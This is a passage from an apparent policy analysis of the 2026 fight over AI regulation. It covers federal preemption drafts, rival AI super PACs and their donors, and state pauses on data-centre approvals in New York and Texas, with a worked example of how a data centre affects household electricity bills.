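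The most serious attempt in Congress came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft came closer than the 2025 moratorium to offering federal rules in exchange for the freeze. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

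By December the main federal proposals had moved away from overriding state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which has passed: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, who had co-written the three-year freeze only six months earlier; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

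### Leading the Future and Public First

While Congress debated, the industry prepared for the 2026 elections, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but can't give them money or coordinate with their campaigns. Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, started some months later.

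The table draws on Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), two Axios articles, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
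| Money | About $100 million at launch | $80 million raised by June 2026, by its non-profit's count |
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna | Anthropic ($40 million, half of it in July 2026) and Amodei ($1 million) |
| Cash in its super PACs, end of June 2026 | $31.5 million in the main one | About $2 million in three |
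| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

Anthropic gave the $40 million to the non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it be used to influence an election. But if Anthropic pays for the non-profit's educational work, the non-profit can spend other donors' money on campaigns, so the condition has less effect than it seems to. In the second quarter alone, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC for Democrats.

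Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was the first target. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City and lost in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of their primary spending, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

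Bores's defeat was an odd victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him, so the attacks may well have made him a contender. By then Leading the Future also supported the RAISE Act. Before signing it, Hochul had got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. The network kept opposing Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

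After June the networks spent mostly on safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

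The election results are a poor measure of the money's influence. Candidates in safe seats would have won anyway, and many Republicans lost in 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. A large fund can also influence candidates it never targets, because they fear it will spend against them. But Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

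### What the campaign's own texts argue

If spending on data centres drives this campaign, one might expect its texts to argue that state laws put that spending at risk. The table sorts the reasons given in four of these texts. The second row combines the launch press release, reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), with a statement by the network's leaders that Fortune quoted.

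| Text | Investment at risk | Competition with China | Differing state rules | Free enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | – | State laws are easier to enforce against American firms than Chinese ones | 781 bills | "Freedom to innovate" |
| Leading the Future's launch, August 2025 | Mentions hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but no loss | China could gain "global AI superiority" | A "patchwork of regulation" | Rules "stifle innovation" |
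| OpenAI's request, October 2025 | – | States could weaken America's global lead | A "patchwork" of security rules | Uncertainty hampers companies |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Mentions "trillions of dollars", but no loss | A race with "adversaries" | 50 different regimes | Companies "must be free to innovate" |

Investment is the least used of the four arguments. Where it appears, it is cited as a sign of how well AI is doing, and nobody claims that a state safety law would leave a data centre empty or a contract unpaid. OpenAI states the scaling premise in its March request, that "investing more in AI will continue to make it better", but it does so pages before the case for preemption and does not connect the two.

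Opponents of state AI laws argue mainly that the laws create a patchwork of rules and help China. Leading the Future combined these arguments when it announced its campaign against Bores, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China" (Newsio, 2025). There was less of a patchwork than the number of bills suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed and that those that became law were modest and similar to what companies already did. Filing similar reports in two states costs a developer little more than filing in one. The frontier laws in California and New York also apply mainly to the largest developers, so the burden on start-ups, which Trump's order emphasises, is a better argument against other kinds of AI law.

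All of this is weak evidence about motive, though. People who fear for their own money rarely give that as the reason for a public policy, and an argument about China persuades more voters than one about the companies' leases would.

### Who pays, and what they own

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with stakes in many young software companies. Sledge describes the network's funders as OpenAI's president and its investors, so the funders have an interest in OpenAI's ability to pay for its contracts. The other backers named at the launch were the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Oracle, SoftBank and Nvidia, which would lose heavily if construction stopped, were not named.

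Infrastructure owners have other ways to lobby. The AI Infrastructure Coalition started in November 2025 to represent chip makers, energy providers, data-centre operators and private equity as well as model developers, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). It supports Trump's AI Action Plan and wants to counter growing scrutiny of the industry. Its existence suggests that the fights over construction and safety laws are partly separate, though model developers take part in both.

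The choice of targets also suggests that protecting data centres was not the campaign's main aim. A halt to construction threatens the investment far more than a safety law does. Yet Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, the author of a safety law, in a race where the eventual winner supports a construction moratorium. This is weaker evidence if Bores also supported a moratorium. Trump's order told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. An order meant mainly to protect data centres would be unlikely to exempt those laws, unless local anger over the centres had made overriding them politically impossible.

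### Rival explanations

Technology investors disliked regulation before AI developers signed contracts for gigawatts of computing capacity. The industry fiercely opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, when Stargate was still a rumour. The campaign's method also predates those contracts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) traces it to the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections through Fairshake, a super PAC with no AI contracts to protect. Investors in software companies gain from light regulation however much computing power those companies rent.

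OpenAI's requests also changed very little as its commitments grew. In March 2025 it had announced Stargate but had not yet signed most of its large contracts. By late October it had promised suppliers roughly a trillion dollars, and it asked for much the same exemption, though it spoke more favorably of the states. If the contracts had driven the request, it should have become broader or more urgent.

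The infrastructure explanation fits Anthropic least well. In 2026 its commitments multiplied, yet it gave $40 million to a group that Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes as opposing preemption without a strong federal standard. Large commitments evidently don't make a developer oppose regulation in general. But testing and transparency requirements don't threaten Anthropic's revenue, and a cynic would add that they may burden smaller rivals more.

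The size of the donations does not show whether donors were protecting their investments. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the congressional races, which would have covered about 18 hours of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026, when it came to about $108 million a day. A donor with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could have spent far more, but even a small risk to that investment would justify a donation of this size.

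On this evidence, a general preference for light regulation explains the timing, donors and targets of the campaign against state safety laws better than the build-out does, so the build-out is probably not the main cause. It did give the campaign richer backers and a larger figure to cite in its press releases.

Political lock-in would mean that the campaign had stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. In Washington, the campaign has so far failed to get the law it wanted, and the bills under discussion have become stricter since June. Congress has not passed a binding federal safety law, but this is poor evidence of the industry's power because Congress deadlocks on much else. New York is a more plausible example, since Hochul weakened the RAISE Act while Leading the Future was attacking it and the White House was threatening states. But she may simply have wanted her state's law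 to match California's.

Donors' private messages and loan agreements could show whether lenders or suppliers had asked developers to fight particular laws. Comparing companies would also help explain their political spending. If infrastructure is the main reason for it, a company's political spending should rise with its unpaid commitments and fall if it cancels contracts. If the main reason is ideology or ordinary business interest, venture investors will keep donating even if construction slumps.

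Developers' responses to the SAFE AI Act could show more clearly whether their compute contracts influence their positions on regulation. The bill would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which could slow the sales that pay for compute. If developers with large compute commitments accept the bill's testing rules but oppose this power, while those with few commitments do not object to it, the contracts would be the most likely reason.

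## State limits on data centres: New York, Texas and the 2026 elections

In the summer of 2026, two governors, a Democrat in New York and a Republican in Texas, stopped approvals for new data centres within three weeks of each other. In November, voters in ten states favoured limits in 40 of 41 local votes. If large commitments prevented governments from changing course, a halt to construction would be the hardest limit to impose, because it threatens the growth that lenders and chip makers are counting on.

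### New York's one-year pause

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. New York's legislature followed on 4 June. Its bill, which passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, would stop certain permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for a year, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

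Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill at that point. On 14 July she issued her own order, which covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental department must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand these sites, unless it had already declared the application complete. The pause lasts while another agency studies how data centres affect energy demand, water, air and noise. The study may take up to a year, so the pause will end by July 2027 unless Hochul extends it.

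DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists exemptions for sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and for Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Local governments can still issue their own permits. Some headlines overstated the order by calling it a "moratorium on construction", because a developer that already has its state permits can keep building.

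Hochul gave local reasons for the moratorium. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, and also mentioned water and noise, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. She was not against the industry, and a week earlier had celebrated the foundations of a $100 billion factory where Micron will make memory chips, many of which go into data centres.

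New York's moratorium halted little committed investment. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) describes a $10 billion pipeline, much of it at an early stage, in a state with the second-highest commercial electricity rate in North America. OpenAI's Georgia campus alone is supposed to cost three times as much. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid, but most of those requests were probably speculative, since data centres typically cost $9–11 billion per gigawatt and $10 billion would pay for only about one.

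The legislature's bill would go further than the order by adding rules on renewable energy, wages and public hearings, some of which would apply to sites as small as 1 megawatt. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on 2 September, according to Hughes (2026) in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

### The freeze in Texas

Texas is a better test because it has Stargate's only working site, at Abilene, and a data centre market second only to Virginia's. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) counted 335 data centres in operation and at least 248 more planned. Governor Greg Abbott had worked to make Texas the centre of the build-out, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, and the state offered one of the country's most generous tax incentives.

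He began to change course on 10 June, when he told the state's utility commission to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need. On 3 August he ordered the commission and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any could move forward.

Developers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90% of that was for data centres. The Berkeley laboratory's main forecast implies that all American data centres will need roughly 150 gigawatts of connections in 2030, so data centre requests in Texas alone were almost three times the forecast national total. Most of these projects will never be built, whatever the governor does.

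Each project must disclose its tax breaks, its expected power and water use, its owners, and what it will do about noise, light and traffic. ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that does not comply.

The audit was smaller than announced. On 14 August officials told the commission that it covered only the 250 to 300 projects in "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first attempt to study large customers together instead of one by one. Requests from these projects still totalled 200 gigawatts. ERCOT had already planned spot checks on them, and its general counsel, Chad Seely, said the order was "moving that verification process now to the front of the line" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By mid-September ERCOT intended to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

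ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero study and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). If it kept to that date, the freeze delayed serious projects by about four months. That matters to a developer who has already ordered chips, but it is short compared with the delays that developers themselves had caused at Abilene and elsewhere.

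At least 43 companies publicly supported the audit, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Texas Tribune. They probably did not expect it to hurt them, since removing speculative applicants leaves more grid capacity for companies with money and tenants. They may also have hoped that praising the governor would lead to gentler laws later. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to curb growth.

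The freeze covers connections to the grid, so a campus that burns its own gas may be able to avoid it at first. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County, for example, has state approval for its own gas plant.

Abbott's plans for the tax code could matter more than the audit. He wants the legislature to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centres in its 2027 session, which, unlike the audit, would permanently raise the cost of every future campus. He also wants it to pass rules on water, noise and new power generation in that session. The exemption cost an estimated $14.6 million in the two budget years 2014–2015. The projection for 2028–2029 is $3.3 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026).

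### The November votes

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports the results of the 41 local data centre measures on the ballot on 3 November. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums in Maine, where the governor had vetoed a statewide version. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of residential land. Voters had also opposed data centres in six earlier votes in 2026, and three more votes were due in December.

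Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Four Ohio towns banned only sites above 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts that autumn, so some of the sites they wanted would still be legal in those towns.

The result of 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", won the state's Senate race, though Democrats did well almost everywhere that night.

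### How a data centre raises other people's bills

An electricity bill covers the grid and the power it carries, and a large new customer affects these two costs differently. Grid costs are mostly fixed, and regulators divide them among customers. The market sets the wholesale price of power, which rises for everyone when demand grows faster than supply.

Suppose a utility's existing customers use 36 TWh a year and pay $1.08 billion for the grid, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale power costs them another 5 cents, so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays $800 a year. Then a developer plans a data centre that will use 4 TWh a year. The data centre needs a $400 million grid upgrade, which costs about $40 million a year with interest and upkeep, and the extra demand raises the wholesale price by 10%.

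| What happens | Household's grid charge | Household's wholesale power | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $300 | $500 | $800 |
| It opens, and all customers share the upgrade | $280 | $550 | $830 |
| It opens and pays for the upgrade itself | $270 | $550 | $820 |
| It never opens, but the utility built the upgrade | $311 | $500 | $811 |
| It never opens, but forecasts had already raised the wholesale price | $311 | $550 | $861 |

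(In the second and third rows, the data centre also pays its share of the old grid.)

The grid charge falls when the data centre opens, even if everyone shares the cost of the upgrade, because the data centre pays part of the existing grid costs. Households lose because the wholesale price rises. If the developer pays for its own upgrade, each household saves $10 in this example but still pays the $50 increase. Households fare worst if the data centre never opens, which is why speculative requests matter.

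The evidence is mixed, as the example would suggest. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024 retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, which fits the falling grid charge. Most regions had spare power in those years, but PJM's region no longer does. The independent monitor estimated that data centres caused up to a quarter of the 76% rise in wholesale prices there, or up to about 19 percentage points. For the household in the example, that would be up to $95 a year.

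The monitor also calculated that data centres, including ones that were only forecast, had added $9.3 billion to what PJM's customers paid for reserve capacity in the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it. These estimates depend on how many power plants would have opened or closed without data centres. They are still good evidence that residents' complaints in PJM's region have a basis, but they are poor evidence for Texas, where wholesale prices rose much less.

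### Promises to pay

Developers had anticipated the anger, and in January and February 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to cover the energy costs of their data centres. Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it the full cost of serving it. Anthropic went furthest, promising to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and to estimate and cover the effect on prices where new power plants were not yet running. In the worked example, Anthropic's promise would cover the $50 as well as the $10, provided people could agree on the estimate.

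Four days after Abbott ordered the audit, OpenAI (2026) wrote to him that AI infrastructure "should pay its own way". The company promised to protect households and small businesses from the infrastructure costs of its projects, use efficient cooling, and support new power generation. By its own account, this required little change, because Abbott's standards "largely reflect practices already embedded" in its work.

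On 10 August Abbott announced that OpenAI had agreed to his standards, which include ending reliance on "outdated taxpayer-funded incentives", according to the Elgin Courier. In its letter, OpenAI promises to give the state information about public incentives but does not offer to forgo them. The company had asked the federal government for a tax credit for AI data centres, and its Ohio campus may get a property tax exemption.

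The promise on infrastructure costs also covers only "OpenAI-developed projects". Crusoe developed Abilene, and Oracle or SoftBank will own the computers at most Stargate sites. OpenAI may well intend the promise to cover these sites, but a lawyer for one of those companies could read it as excluding them. On wholesale prices, the letter contains only an offer to "work to support" new power plants, with no amount or date.

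In November 2026 OpenAI made further commitments and policy proposals, and suggested calling data centres "compute campuses". The name suits a site with several buildings and its own power station, but it is unlikely to win over neighbours who object to the power station.

A promise in a letter or a blog post does not entitle a household to a refund unless a regulator or a contract makes the promise enforceable.

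| Promise or rule | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company promises of early 2026 | Energy costs, and in Anthropic's case price effects | Nobody outside the company, until a utility writes them into a contract or a regulated rate |
| OpenAI's letter to Abbott | Infrastructure costs of OpenAI-developed projects | Nobody, though Texas could hold the company to it when it writes laws |
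| Abbott's directives of June and August | Grid infrastructure and disclosure | The utility commission and ERCOT, which can refuse a connection |
| New York's proposed grid fund and insurance pool | New clean power, and losses from projects that fail | Nobody yet, because regulators are only considering them |
| Perry, Ohio, Issue 16 | Financial guarantees to the community | The community, when a large developer seeks certain tax incentives |

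Texas has made some progress towards binding rules. According to DLA Piper, its regulators had responded to the June directive by August with several measures, including requiring data centres to help lower residential bills and rules against diverting existing power from the grid. Those measures address wholesale prices as well as upgrades. As in PJM, making developers pay in advance would also commit them more firmly to their projects.

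### What the objections have to do with scaling

Electricity bills come up in nearly every account of the opposition, and they were central to both governors' orders. Water, land and noise are the next most common complaints. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger about utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Some people also object that the sites bring few permanent jobs, and the Energy Department's estimate for Paducah supports that objection.

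None of these objections depends on whether more compute yields more capable AI. A resident of Grove City could agree with all of Altman's essay and still not want to pay for the power line. A warehouse or smelter that used as much land, water and electricity would draw much the same complaints, and Grove City's measure applies to any development above its thresholds. The objections are to the last of the developers' five steps, that government should remove obstacles and perhaps pay.

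Fear of AI itself is harder to trace, because ballots don't record why people voted. Bernie Sanders wants to halt data centres partly because developers call their own technology dangerous, and some voters surely agree, or expect AI to take their jobs. Such fears probably make people less willing to put up with noise and higher bills for the sake of AI, even where campaign leaflets mention only water. But Hochul exempted the state's own AI consortium from her order, and Abbott wants Texas to keep its data centres, so neither was trying to slow AI down.

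The limits could still affect scaling because they are based on size. Developers can answer users' queries from many small sites, but they prefer to train models on campuses of 1 gigawatt or more. Matching one such campus would take about forty sites just under Ohio's 25-megawatt limit, and linking them for a single training run would be slow and awkward. If caps like this became common, they would hamper training larger models much more than using existing ones, though nobody appears to have designed them for that purpose.

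### Who wanted the data centres, and where they can go

Some groups stand to gain from data centres, as political lock-in would predict. Building unions want the construction work, towns want the property tax, and landowners can sell a field for far more if a data centre is allowed on it. Governors Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan and Gavin Newsom of California sided with the developers, citing economic opportunities.

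These groups influenced the terms of the limits more than they prevented them. Hochul's order provides for a framework that gives unions "a seat at the table" on wages and labour agreements and helps towns bargain for payments from developers. WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a copy of the governor's press release, promises that projects can proceed once the state has settled its standards. A union or mayor who expects better terms in a year has less reason to fight a pause. In Wilmington, the owners of the four areas lost the vote.

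Neither governor's order shuts a working data centre, and New York's also exempts completed applications. This is consistent with the idea that existing investment discourages states from imposing limits on it, but American permitting usually works this way, since a state that cancels an approved project risks a lawsuit. Texas froze approvals even though OpenAI and Anthropic had signed commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Those commitments may have helped to keep the freeze short, but ERCOT's earlier plans for the same checks are an equally good explanation.

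Nobody has yet measured whether the limits reduced construction or only moved it. Most of the affected construction will probably move elsewhere. OpenAI had hundreds of proposals to choose from when it looked for Stargate sites, so a developer turned away by an Ohio town has many other places to try. New York had few projects to lose. AI construction helped to raise estimated national growth for July to September 2026, when both pauses were in force, but this is weak evidence about the limits' effect, because builders in that quarter were working on sites approved long before.

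A developer that moves a project still loses time because it joins the back of another grid queue, and it pays for idle chips if they arrive before the building is ready. The delay and expense grow as more places refuse data centres, and some of those places are hard to replace. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which is in the largest data-centre market in the world, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Cloud companies cluster there to be close to one another's networks, so a site in another state is a poor substitute for many of their customers, though it would be adequate for training a model.
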